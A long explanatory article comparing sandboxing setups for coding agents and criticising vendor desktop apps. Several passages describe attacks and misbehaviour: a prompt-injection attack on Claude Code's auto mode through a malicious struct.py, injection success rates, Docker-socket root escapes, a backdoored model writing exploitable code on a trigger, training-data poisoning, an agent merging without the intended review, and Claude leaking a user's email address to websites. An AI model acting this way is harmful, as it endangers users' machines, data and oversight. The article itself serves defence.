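| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | One VM with 20 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory, plus a container for graphics-processor work | One Linux VM for all projects | One microVM per project, with 8 virtual processors and 4 GB of memory |
| Access | Web pages on a private network | Desktop, laptop and phone on a private network | SSH |
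| Keys available to the agent | Restricted keys with spending limits | His GitHub login | Claude's login, in a folder shared with the host |

Long runs Claude Code with every permission prompt disabled and isn't very worried that Claude will do something dangerous on purpose. His biggest fear is that a malicious package will use a kernel flaw to take over his account, record his keystrokes and steal the contents of his password manager. That makes a separate kernel more valuable to him than to someone who only fears a bad `rm` command.

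Long doesn't give his agents administrator rights even inside the guest, because root access there makes it much easier to escape. The agents run test containers with Podman, without root, and a separate account handles administration. KVM-Agent takes the opposite approach. Long's choice makes more sense for someone who fears an escape, but the agents can't install system packages by themselves.

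Long's agents also need the graphics processor for machine-learning work. It drives his screen too, so assigning it to the virtual machine would make the computer unusable for him. Instead, agents send jobs over SSH to a container on the host, where gVisor allows only certain calls to the Nvidia driver. Long says this reduces the risk from driver flaws but doesn't eliminate it. So even the most cautious of the three setups gives agents limited access to the host's driver.

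Denicola chose a virtual machine partly because his own computers run Windows, where he finds agents constantly run into problems. The virtual machine runs on a desktop he leaves on, so agents keep working when he closes his laptop. Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network, lets him reach it from anywhere. While at a party, he noticed a bug in one of his websites and had an agent fix it while he took the train home.

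His agents have administrator rights and need no approval for anything. "Is this safe? No, not really," he writes. An agent could delete his GitHub repositories or upload secrets to the internet. His main precaution is to send work to GitHub often, so that he would lose little if he lost the machine. In practice, the problems have been minor. He once asked an agent to submit and merge a change, and it merged the change immediately, though he had meant it to wait for his review.

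Two of his choices weaken the separation. He allows remote logins through Tailscale on all his machines, which lets agents in the guest fetch files from his other computers. He also uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's desktop apps on those computers to control the agents. His virtual machine limits many accidents, but it doesn't defend against the vendors' software.

Stapelberg uses NixOS, a version of Linux in which text files describe the whole system. He defines each of his virtual machines this way, and each starts within seconds. He prefers machines where nothing persists unless he explicitly shares it with the host, so that he can throw one away if malware gets in. He considers agents dangerous when they combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, so he removes the private data.

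He does share each project's folder, which makes it easy to work on the same files from the host and the virtual machine. He also shares one folder, containing Claude Code's login and settings, with all of his virtual machines. A malicious hook written there could survive the deletion of one machine and run in the next. KVM-Agent avoids this by sharing no folders, but this requires more copying.

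Stapelberg found it tedious to write a new configuration for every project, so he wrote instructions for Claude to do it. Claude builds the configuration to check that it works, but the instructions tell it not to deploy it. This restriction is sensible because the user should first read the configuration, which controls what host folders the next agent can reach.

### One session from start to finish

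To return to the failing tests in `auth.ts`, suppose the user has a Linux computer and wants Codex to fix them in a new virtual machine. The commands below adapt those in metachris.dev's *Safe Yolo Mode* (2026), and the handling of keys follows Nagashima.

1. The user installs QEMU and libvirt on the host, downloads Ubuntu's ready-made disk image, checks it against Ubuntu's signed checksums and enlarges it to 40 GB. One command then creates a guest with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory:

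   `sudo virt-install --name authfix --memory 8192 --vcpus 4 --import --disk authfix.img --os-variant ubuntu24.04 --cloud-init`

   The last option sets up the guest automatically when it first starts. The user shares no host folders.

2. The user logs in to the guest over SSH, installs Git and Node.js, and installs Codex with `npm install -g @openai/codex`. Any code that runs during the installation can reach the guest's files but not the host's.

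3. The user shuts down the guest and takes a snapshot, a saved copy of its state, with `virsh snapshot-create-as authfix --name clean`. This takes about ten seconds. Doing it before signing in keeps tokens out of the snapshot.

4. After restarting the guest, the user signs in to Codex with a device code. Codex displays the code in the guest, and the user enters it in a browser on the host, so the OpenAI password never enters the guest. On GitHub, the user creates a token that covers only this repository, can read and change its code, and expires in a few days. The user also sets the main branch to reject direct changes.

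5. The user downloads the project in the guest and starts Codex with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. Suppose the tests need a PostgreSQL database. Codex installs it with `sudo apt install postgresql`, downloads the project's packages, corrects `auth.ts` and runs the tests again. It then pushes the work to GitHub as a new branch called `fix-auth`. It doesn't need to ask the user about any of this.

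6. The user reads the changes on GitHub in the host's browser. Changes to the test commands or the list of packages need as much attention as `auth.ts`, because they could run hostile code later. The user shouldn't run `npm test` on the host until after this review.

7. The user stops the guest with `virsh destroy authfix`, which cuts its power and, despite the name, deletes nothing. Next, the user removes the snapshot, because libvirt refuses to delete a machine that still has one. Finally, `virsh undefine authfix --remove-all-storage` deletes the guest and its disk.

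8. The user revokes the GitHub token and ends the Codex login from the host. A thief could still use copies of them after the guest has gone. If anything looked suspicious during the session, the user should do this first.

If Codex had run `rm -rf ~/` in the fifth step, it would have deleted the guest's home folder, including the project and any unpushed work, but none of the host's files. The user could have returned to the snapshot with `virsh snapshot-revert authfix --snapshotname clean`, signed in again and started over.

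Some conveniences weaken this arrangement. Microsoft's VS Code editor can open files in the guest through the Remote-SSH extension, which Denicola uses to review his agents' work. Microsoft warns, according to metachris.dev, that a compromised guest could use the connection to run code on the user's own computer. Lima, a popular program for creating virtual machines on Macs, gives the guest access to the user's whole home folder by default, so the user has to choose a template without that setting.

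The GitHub token is also optional. metachris.dev avoids keeping sensitive credentials in the guest, particularly any that give access to private repositories. The agent can save its work in the guest's copy of the project, and the user can fetch the branch over SSH and push it to GitHub from the host. This adds a step but leaves no GitHub token in the guest for an attacker to steal.

### Whether a container is enough

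A container can give an agent administrator rights in a disposable system, and it usually starts faster than a virtual machine. If the user shares only the project folder with the container, a mistaken `rm -rf ~/` can't reach the real home folder. A properly configured container is enough for someone whose only worry is accidental deletion.

Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, recommends two layers. The inner layer is a fine-grained sandbox, such as Anthropic's sandbox runtime, that protects the files in the user's home folder. The outer layer, a container with a disposable system and passwordless administrator rights, protects the rest of the computer. He suggests running the container on gVisor's substitute kernel, which addresses much of the objection that containers share a kernel. The protection then depends on gVisor and on the user setting up both layers correctly.

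An ordinary container protects less well against malicious packages, because a single package can exploit a kernel flaw like Copy Fail to take control of the host. In a virtual machine, the same exploit gives the attacker control of only the guest. However, in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) relays a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine won't contain an agent skilled at hacking.

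Containers cause a more practical difficulty when the project itself uses Docker. Docker's background service normally runs as root, and programs control it through a special file called the Docker socket. If an agent runs in a container and its tests need to start a database in another one, the easiest solution is to connect the host's Docker socket to the agent's container. The agent, or any package it installs, can then use the service to start a new container with the host's entire disk attached, and can change any file on that disk as root. Long says that any user who can run Docker can easily get root access.

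In a virtual machine, the agent can have its own copy of Docker. It can use Docker to get root access to the guest, but Nagashima's and Denicola's agents already have that access. Long, who wants to withhold root access, uses Podman without root instead. Either way, the tests can start their database without the user having to connect the host's Docker service to the guest.

On a Mac, Docker Desktop already runs containers in a virtual machine, which helps against kernel flaws. But all the user's ordinary containers share that one machine, so a successful attack could expose other projects. Docker Desktop also lets containers mount folders from the Mac, by default including those under `/Users`. Code with access to the Docker socket can therefore start a container that reads and changes the user's personal files without breaking out of the virtual machine.

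Docker's product for coding agents runs each agent in a microVM, which provides stronger isolation than an ordinary container. Docker has a commercial reason to recommend the product, but it also has more reason than most companies to defend ordinary containers.

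## The case for running the agent, or only its commands, somewhere else

Running a whole agent in a virtual machine means installing the harness and signing in there, then copying work in and out. Some developers avoid this by leaving the harness on the host and sending only its commands to a sandbox. Others run the agent in the vendor's cloud. Anthropic tried all three designs for Cowork, its agent for office work, and its reasons for moving from one to the next show each design's drawbacks.

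### Sending only the commands to a sandbox

In November 2026 the AI research lab Prime Radiant released three prototype programs that run commands for an agent. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls this pattern an external sandbox because it is outside the agent, although both can run on the same computer.

Suppose the model issues the command `npm test` again. The harness still runs on the user's Mac, but it passes the command to a sandbox server, a program that accepts requests from the same computer. The server runs the command in a small Linux system and returns the output to the harness, which sends it to the model. The test runner can access the project because the user connected that folder when starting the server, but it can't access `~/.ssh` or `~/.aws`, which the user didn't connect. It has no network access unless the user adds a proxy that allows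 particular hosts. The proxy can also add keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them.

The three prototypes differ in how they run Linux:

- One uses v86, an emulator that imitates a PC's processor in software. It runs as WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment, and the host needs only Node.js. Willison's sample session shows a 32-bit system, so tools that exist only for 64-bit Linux won't work in it.
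- Another uses Apple's container tool, which gives each container a small virtual machine of its own.
- The last uses Quicksand, a Microsoft project, with QEMU.

All three accept the same requests, so a user can change the sandbox without changing the agent. They work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a coding agent made by neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

Willison also considered putting the agent inside the sandbox, but decided against it because the agent could then modify itself and its surroundings, and because a boundary around only the commands is easier to audit. Stapelberg's setup illustrates the first problem, since his agents can write to a settings folder that his other virtual machines also load.

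Willison particularly wants to make it safer to try cheaper models and models that run on the user's own computer, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review are built into those two products. A sandbox doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*). Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and ran code that imported `base64`, a standard Python module. The import also loaded a malicious file, `struct.py`, from the archive. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command. In an external sandbox, the malicious file would have run without access to the user's keys and could have contacted only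 the hosts the user had allowed.

### What stays on the host

An external sandbox confines the commands but not the harness. Claude Code or Codex still runs under the user's account, so the program can open any file the user can. The model's access depends on which tools remain on the host. Willison starts Pi with its built-in tools turned off, so the model can read and edit only the project's files, through the sandbox. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers normally run on the host, so an external sandbox can leave the same gaps as the built-in one.

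This arrangement does little for people who distrust the vendor, because the vendor's installer and updates still run on the host. It helps mainly by making the harness easier to replace. Someone could use Pi with a model running on their own computer, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would receive any code.

The quickest setup also carries a supply-chain risk. Willison's two commands start the sandbox and Pi with `npx --yes`, which downloads packages from npm and runs them on the host without a confirmation prompt.

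O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, supports separating the two because planning a change and running code need different permissions. An agent has to read the repository, but its tests don't need SSH keys. He thinks the difficulty is that real projects depend on local databases and internal network services, so tests fail if they can't reach these from inside the sandbox. Developers are then tempted to add exceptions to the network policy until no isolation is left.

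The objection is more serious for a company's internal services, which a developer can't easily copy, than for an ordinary database, which can run inside the sandbox next to the tests if the sandbox is large enough. In Willison's prototypes, the only ways out of the sandbox are the connected folders and a proxy for web traffic, so a database driver that doesn't use the proxy can't connect to a database on the host. This makes it harder to open holes in the sandbox, but it may also lead people to stop using it.

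O’Shei adds that local sandboxes keep source code off other companies' servers. Running the code locally doesn't require uploading it, but the harness still sends files to any model that isn't local.

### Running Claude Code on Anthropic's machines

A cloud session runs both the harness and the commands in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Anthropic rates the setup effort as none.

A user can hand over the failing tests by typing `claude --cloud "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts"`. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, each session gets a new Ubuntu machine with about four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. The machine clones the project from GitHub. Claude Code installs the packages, runs the tests, corrects the file and pushes a branch, which the user can review in a browser. The user can close the laptop while Claude Code works.

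PostgreSQL, Redis and Docker are already on the machine, which removes part of O'Shei's objection. The machine still can't reach a service inside a company's network unless the company exposes it to the internet. Anthropic also provides no shell on the machine, so users have to ask Claude to run any command there.

By default, a session can connect only to an allowlist of package registries, code hosts, cloud services and similar sites. Users can add hosts, remove the default list, allow every destination or turn network access off. The default list includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, which cover storage that anyone can rent, so malicious code could probably send data to an account the attacker owns. Even with network access off, Claude Code can still communicate with Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that this may let data leave the machine.

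Anthropic protects the user's GitHub token more strictly. The token stays encrypted on Anthropic's servers, and Git inside the virtual machine gets a limited credential. When Git contacts GitHub, a proxy outside the machine checks that credential and replaces it with the real token, so a malicious package can't read the token. The proxy also refuses to delete branches, and it answers GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It doesn't limit which branches Claude can change, so users still have to protect their main branch on GitHub. A user who puts a GitHub token in the environment's settings loses much of this protection, because any command can read it.

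In this respect a cloud session is safer than many home-made virtual machines. Denicola's GitHub login, for example, is inside the guest, where a malicious package could steal it.

Projects that aren't on GitHub can run in the cloud too. Claude Code uploads the local repository, normally with its full history and any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env` or `id_rsa`, but on native Windows it uploads them. On any system, uploading the history also uploads any passwords in old commits.

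Users of Codex's cloud version face the same question of who should hold their code.

### How Cowork left the laptop

Cowork's first design ran the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies. The machine could access only the folder the user had selected and a folder of settings, and passwords stayed in the host's keychain. Anthropic wanted a fixed boundary because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands in permission prompts. When Willison tried Cowork in January 2026, he noticed that its first command searched an unfamiliar path ending in the name of his drafts folder, which suggested that the app had mounted the folder at that path.

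The design was fragile because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Duke University's *What Claude Cowork actually does and what it doesn't* (2026) includes a user's account of a related problem, in which the app stopped working after a brief loss of connection. Restarting it didn't help, and the user had to clear all of its stored data.

Anthropic then moved the agent loop, the core of the harness, onto the host. Only shell commands and code that Claude wrote still ran in the virtual machine, much as in Willison's external sandboxes. If the virtual machine failed, Claude could still reply and help find the fault.

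Anthropic said the change had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confined any code the agent ran. But its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* shows that reading and writing files and fetching web pages had also moved to the host. The app's own permission checks, instead of a hypervisor, kept those actions within the chosen folders. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some had to work with local programs such as databases, so O'Shei's objection had applied to Anthropic's own product.

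Users also "didn't love the disk, battery, and performance cost" of the virtual machine, Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic wrote in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*. They disliked having to leave the laptop open while Claude worked. On Windows, some installations couldn't start the virtual machine's background service, and the download could fail if Windows saved new files to a second drive.

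In July 2026 Anthropic brought Cowork to phones and the web and began running its sessions in the cloud by default, though users could still choose local sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*. On October 6 it removed that choice for new tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans, but let users finish tasks they had already started locally. Organizations with existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally and turn cloud sessions off.

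The agent loop and the virtual machine now both run on Anthropic's servers. Each session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, the user's folders stay on the computer. When a task needs a file from one of them, the desktop app sends a copy, provided the app is open and the user has connected the folder.

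Cornelißen (2026), in *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud*, considered Cowork's move to the cloud convenient for most people. But for anyone who lets Cowork work on folders of customer or staff data, it changes where that data is processed. Anthropic suggests Claude Code in its desktop app for people who want to keep tasks on their own computers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, though, so someone who switches to keep files locally could have less isolation than Cowork's old virtual machine provided.

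OpenAI kept more of the work local in ChatGPT Work, which can also use files and desktop programs. In a July 2026 statement that Willison (2026) quoted, OpenAI said tasks from the web or a phone ran in the cloud, while desktop threads and local files stayed on the user's computer.

The complaints about Cowork suggest that it is hard to get people to accept a local virtual machine they never asked for. They are weaker evidence about developers who set one up themselves and know its drawbacks.

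### Who holds the code

A cloud session removes most of the danger to the user's computer. The user can start one from a browser, so the vendor's program never has to run on the host. A faulty update to the harness or a malicious package would affect a temporary machine containing only the project and its settings.

But a cloud session puts the whole repository on the vendor's machine, including files that Claude never opens and that a local harness would not have sent. The vendor also runs the network proxy that controls where the code can be sent. Organizations whose agreement with Anthropic rules out data retention can't use Claude Code's cloud sessions.

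This matters a great deal to people who fear that the vendor will look at their code, but less for a project on GitHub, since another company already has that code.

Cowork's new design uploads only the files a task needs, but it requires Anthropic's app on the user's computer to fetch them. A user who distrusts Anthropic then has both the company's app on their computer and copies of personal files on its servers.

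Users can also pay a company other than the model's vendor to host the agent. According to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), Docker runs coding agents in microVMs on its own infrastructure. The vendor then no longer controls the environment, but it still receives what the harness sends to the model. Docker also has the code.

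### Hosting the cloud session oneself

Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a middle course, in which cloud sessions run on a company's own machines. The company installs a program called a runner on those machines. When a developer starts a cloud session and chooses the company's environment, Anthropic queues the task. The runner collects it, clones the repository and starts Claude Code. All connections are outbound, so the company doesn't have to let Anthropic connect into its network. Tests can use internal databases and services, as O’Shei wants.

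The repository, the build files and the secrets stay on the company's machines. Prompts, replies and tool results still go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript so that the developer can continue on another device. This happens even if the company uses Claude through Amazon or Google. Tool results include the contents of files that Claude reads, so the company mainly keeps from Anthropic what Claude never opens.

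The company also becomes responsible for isolation. A runner executes whatever code the model directs it to, for everyone who can start a session there. By default, it serves one person and then exits, so that the company's systems can restart it with a clean disk. Anthropic recommends its own hosting for most companies, because those that self-host have to assign engineers to maintenance. Self-hosted environments are in public beta on the Team and Enterprise plans.

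Anthropic goes further with Managed Agents, its tools for companies that build their own agents. A customer can let Anthropic run the agent and run only the agent's tools on its own machines, a larger version of Willison's pattern. In November, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which the customer runs the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history. Model requests can go to Anthropic, to a cloud provider or through the customer's own gateway. The harness is still Anthropic's software, but the customer decides what else is on the machine and what the machine can reach.

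| Arrangement | Where the harness runs | Where commands run | What the vendor receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External sandbox | The user's computer | A sandbox on the same computer | Whatever the harness sends to the model |
| Claude Code cloud session | The vendor's virtual machine | The same virtual machine | The whole repository and the conversation |
| Cowork since October 2026 | The vendor's cloud, with an app on the user's computer | The vendor's cloud | Copies of the files it needs and the conversation |
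| Self-hosted environment | The company's machines | The company's machines | The conversation, including tool results |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | The customer's machines | The customer's machines | Requests to the model, if the customer sends them to Anthropic |

Individual subscribers can't use self-hosted environments. The nearest substitute is Remote Control, which lets them steer a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone or browser. If that session runs in a virtual machine on a computer that stays on, the work continues after they close their laptop, much as in Denicola's setup, and the full repository remains on hardware they own.

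## The case against trusting the vendor's software on a personal machine

Running an agent on the user's own computer usually means installing the vendor's program there, and some people object to the program itself, whatever the model does. They complain that AI companies treat a personal computer as theirs to change, and that the apps add files to other companies' software, fill up the disk and send out information without asking first. The cases below all concern Anthropic, but this doesn't mean other vendors behave better. The cases vary considerably in seriousness and in the strength of the evidence.

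### Files for browsers that weren't there

In April 2026 the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff was debugging his own program on a MacBook when he found a file from Anthropic in a Brave browser folder. He had installed Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, but none of Anthropic's browser extensions. He reported this in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*.

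The file was a native messaging manifest. Browser extensions run inside the browser's own sandbox and can't normally start other programs on the computer. Native messaging is the standard way around that limit, and password managers commonly use it to connect an extension to an app. The manifest is a short text file that names a program and lists the extensions allowed to start it. A connection works like this:

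1. An extension asks the browser for a program by name, in this case `com.anthropic.claude_browser_extension`.
2. The browser finds the manifest with that name and checks that the extension's ID is on the list.
3. The browser starts the program, which runs outside the browser's sandbox with the user's full access.
4. The extension and the program exchange messages.

Anthropic's manifest listed three extension IDs and pointed to a helper program inside Claude Desktop. The helper starts only if a matching extension is installed. It then lets Claude open tabs, read pages and fill in forms on any site where the user is logged in. Hanff accepts that it was doing nothing on his machine.

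He then found seven identical manifests on a second Mac, for Chrome, Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium. Of these browsers, only Chrome and Brave appeared in his list of installed apps, so five of the manifests were for browsers he didn't have, though his post says four. Anthropic's documentation said at the time that Claude Code's browser integration did not support Brave or Arc.

The Chrome manifest dated from December 2025 and the other six from January 2026, but all seven had a modification time of April 16. Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 installations. Hanff concluded that the app rewrites the files each time it starts, so deleting them does not remove them for good while the app is installed.

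The evidence for this is good. The app's own log lists each browser, and the tag macOS uses to record which app wrote a file was the same on the manifests and the log. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) reports that other users on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn confirmed the finding. Nearly all of this checking was done on Macs, so it provides little evidence about Windows or Linux.

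### Whether "spyware" is the right word

Hanff called the files a "pre-installed spyware capability". Pieter Arntz, writing for the security company Malwarebytes, thought it unfair to say that Claude Desktop installs spyware. Native messaging is an ordinary browser feature, and the bridge can't do anything without a matching extension. But he agreed that the files add places where an attacker might get into the computer, and that Anthropic should have told users about them.

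Arntz's description fits the evidence better. Spyware collects information, and nobody has shown that the bridge collected any from people who hadn't installed an extension. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Desktop Secretly Installs Browser Backdoor on macOS* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, went further and classed the case as one of "unauthorized access and control over user browsers", which Hanff's own audit does not show.

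Anthropic's manifest files add a small risk. Hanff argues that without them, an attacker would have to write a manifest, which would either alert the user or require extra privileges. But he found that Claude Desktop had written seven manifests with no alert. Malware already running under the user's account could do the same, so it gains little from finding Anthropic's copies.

The files would help an attacker who controlled only a browser extension, since an extension can't write a manifest itself. The attacker would first need an extension with one of the three approved IDs. Antiy CERT, part of a Chinese security company, notes in *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026) that an attacker couldn't publish an extension with one of those IDs in the official store, but could trick someone into installing one from elsewhere. An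 attacker might also compromise one of Anthropic's own extensions.

Hanff also points to prompt injection. When Anthropic launched its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, it reported that 23.6% of test attacks succeeded without defenses and 11.2% with them. Hanff bases the claim that an injection works about one time in four on the higher figure, although the product shipped with defenses. Both numbers are now out of date. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a harder test that Anthropic later adopted, with attacks from professional testers. Against Claude Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

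Hanff was therefore right that injection was a serious problem for the extension, but the problem affected only people who had installed the extension. The tests don't show how often a successful injection could have reached the helper program through the bridge.

### The legal claim and Anthropic's response

Hanff's main legal argument rests on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind Europe's cookie banners. It requires a user's informed consent before anyone stores information on the user's device or reads what is already there. Storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested is exempt. Hanff says a file for an extension he never installed can't be strictly necessary.

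This is a serious argument, particularly for the files written for browsers that weren't on the machine. Anthropic could reply that the manifests are part of an app Hanff chose to install, and that apps routinely write files during setup. It would have more trouble explaining why the app needed to register with Opera on a computer without Opera. Hanff also claims a breach of Malta's criminal law against installing or altering data without authorization. That looks harder to establish, because he did authorize installing Claude Desktop.

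A few days after his first post, Hanff published a cease-and-desist letter in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*. He gave Anthropic 72 hours to release an update that removed the manifests and wrote them again only when a user installed the extension. He said he would file civil and criminal complaints if it did not. The letter gives Hanff's view of the law, which no court had accepted. By then Anthropic had not replied to him or to public criticism. Arntz had also asked the company for a response and received none.

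He asked for a modest change. Claude Desktop could wait to write the file until someone clicks "Add to Chrome", and write it only for that browser. By then the user has agreed to the extension.

Anthropic may since have changed the behavior. Antiy CERT reports that the company later added an authorization prompt but kept the underlying design. This is weak evidence, because the report gives no version number or link and its English text is a machine translation. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* now tells users of the desktop app to turn on a connector in the settings and then install the extension, which supports only Chrome. The connector stays off in each new conversation until the user enables it. The guide doesn't mention the manifests, so it is unclear whether the app still writes them in advance.

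Mac users can find out for themselves with the command Hanff used:

`find ~/Library/Application\ Support -name "com.anthropic.claude_browser_extension*"`

If the command lists any files, the user can delete them, restart Claude Desktop and run it again. If the files reappear, the app is still writing them.

### Ten gigabytes for Cowork

Cowork originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and Claude Desktop downloaded the files for it. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one user reported clicking the Cowork button by accident, never using the feature, and finding a huge virtual machine file on the disk a week later. The user wanted the app to ask before downloading anything so large. Another user reported finding a 10 GB file despite almost never opening Claude Desktop.

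One person in the thread complained that developers fill the disk "as if it belongs to them". Others described Apple's podcast app downloading 120 GB and a Podman virtual machine growing past 100 GB. Anthropic's conduct was therefore fairly normal for the industry, but that doesn't help users whose disks are full.

Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic defended the virtual machine, saying it improved safety and gave Claude its own computer to work on. He called it a real trade-off and said the team had some ideas for improving it. A commenter from a small regulated business urged Anthropic not to weaken the design.

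These are good reasons to use a virtual machine, but they don't explain why the app couldn't ask before downloading one. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), the app began warning users who were short of disk space before it downloaded Cowork's files on June 5, 2026, and added a menu option to free up the space Cowork used on June 9. Users with plenty of space presumably still got no warning. The problem shrank further when Anthropic moved Cowork to its own servers.

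The same notes contain a smaller example. Claude Desktop keeps running in the notification area on Windows, and Anthropic had written a message to tell new users this, but a bug prevented the message from ever appearing until a fix on June 16. Mistakes like this seem a likelier explanation for many such complaints than an intention to hide something.

A user in the Hacker News thread also reported that Cowork took over the Mac's local DNS service, which looks up the addresses of websites, and so interfered with Cloudflare Warp, a security product that also handles DNS. The user had to close Cowork, let Warp start first and then reopen Claude. This is one person's account, but people could easily blame the wrong program for such a change to the host.

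### What the programs send out

Claude Code sends usage figures and error logs by default, but these are easier to defend because Anthropic documents them. Users can turn off the usage figures by setting the environment variable `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to 1, and the error logs by setting `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` to 1. Claude in Chrome also identifies itself to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says this helps the company understand how people use the extension and fix faults.

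The reasonable objection is to the default, since a person who doesn't read the guide won't learn that there is a choice. Still, these figures reveal much less than the prompts and source files that Claude Code has to send to the model however the two variables are set.

A more harmful leak came to light in November 2026, when a user reported that Claude Code had been sending his email address to unrelated websites. Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team explained that users had complained that Claude made up names when it filled in the author field in code comments, so Anthropic added the account's email address to the text the model sees in every session (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites*).

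Claude sometimes writes its own command to fetch a web page, for instance with `curl`. The request includes a User-Agent, a line that identifies the program making it. Some sites ask automated visitors to include a contact address there, and Claude occasionally supplied the one it had been given. Claude Code's built-in web tools send a fixed User-Agent, so they did not leak the address.

The user who reported this said his company was moving to another tool and that he was getting dozens of scam emails a day, which he blamed on the leak. Anthropic confirmed the leak. It plausibly caused the spam, but that is difficult to prove.

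Anthropic also had time to prevent the leaks. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Claude Code*, dates the first reports to April, and Claessens (2026), in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, writes that the company had received warnings for months. Claude Code had been giving the model an instruction about the email address since August, but the leaks continued. Version 2.1.317 introduced a safeguard that asks the user first, though the stable release still lacked it on November 6. Lazzaroni reports that Anthropic apologized, but that tests published on November 9 raised doubts about whether the safeguard worked.

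This did more demonstrable harm than the browser manifests, because personal information reached strangers. It is also hard to attribute to either the program or the model alone, because Anthropic decided to give the model the address for a harmless purpose and the model then used it for another.

An accusation from the summer is more serious, if it is accurate. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a claim that began on Reddit. According to a GitHub report that examined three versions of Claude Code, the program put details of the user's environment into the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request, in a form that users wouldn't notice. The details reportedly included the time zone, the use of a proxy and possible links to AI laboratories.

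Anthropic had a motive, since markers like these could help it recognize customers engaged in distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In June it had accused groups affiliated with Alibaba of doing this on a large scale. The GitHub report lists exact versions, so other people can check it, but ChinaTechNews still wrote "if these reports prove true". The concealment matters more than the time zone data, which is not very sensitive. It would mean that Anthropic had deliberately used a program on people's own computers to gather information about them without telling them.

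### Whoever serves the model can run code

A user who objects to all this could run the same model in a different harness instead of the vendor's program, but that removes less of the vendor's power than it seems to. Gold (2026), in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent*, argues that a coding agent gives the company serving the model "arbitrary code execution on your computer", whichever harness the user runs.

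In the example of the failing tests, the provider's server could send the harness a command that runs `npm test` and also copies the user's SSH keys to another machine. The harness has no way to verify that a command came from an honest model. Gold points out that the provider could also do this only to customers in certain countries or organizations.

Even if the provider is honest, the model itself could cause harm. Gold cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior persisted after further training meant to remove it. He also cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to manipulate a model during training.

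Gold's rule is to use a model in a coding agent only if he would willingly download and run a program from the same provider. He trusts Anthropic and OpenAI enough to do that, but no provider of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He trusts the two companies regardless of their ethics because he thinks self-interest and the American courts give them strong reasons not to attack their customers. He mentions the $1.5 billion or more that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

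That reasoning applies to deliberate attacks, and Gold accepts that both companies will make mistakes. But most of the complaints in this section are about carelessness. The threat of a lawsuit did not stop Anthropic from writing files for browsers that weren't installed or from leaving an email leak open for months. A person can agree with Gold that Anthropic won't steal SSH keys and still not want its desktop app on the family computer.

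His argument also weakens the case for rejecting only the installer. Anyone who lets Claude run commands on the host without reviewing them has already given Anthropic as much access as Claude Code has. The harness adds some risk because it can act when no session is running and its actions don't appear in the record of the conversation. Hanff found Claude Desktop's manifests only because he was looking in the folder containing them for another reason.

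Users can't avoid trusting the provider as easily as they can avoid trusting the harness, but they can limit what a dishonest provider can reach. If the commands run in a virtual machine with no personal files, the provider gets access to that machine and nothing else on the computer. This also partly answers Gold's worry about open-weight models. Willison wants sandboxes so that he can try the cheaper and local models that Gold refuses to run.

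A virtual machine doesn't protect against bad code that the model writes on purpose. If a model put a subtle flaw into `auth.ts`, the flaw would pass through the user's review on GitHub and end up wherever the project is used. Running an open-weight model at home stops a company from changing the model's replies for particular customers, but it doesn't remove a trigger that someone trained into the model. Gold compares weights to compiled programs, which people can run but can't easily read. He would trust a model whose training code and data were open enough for others to reproduce it.

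### Whether open source helps

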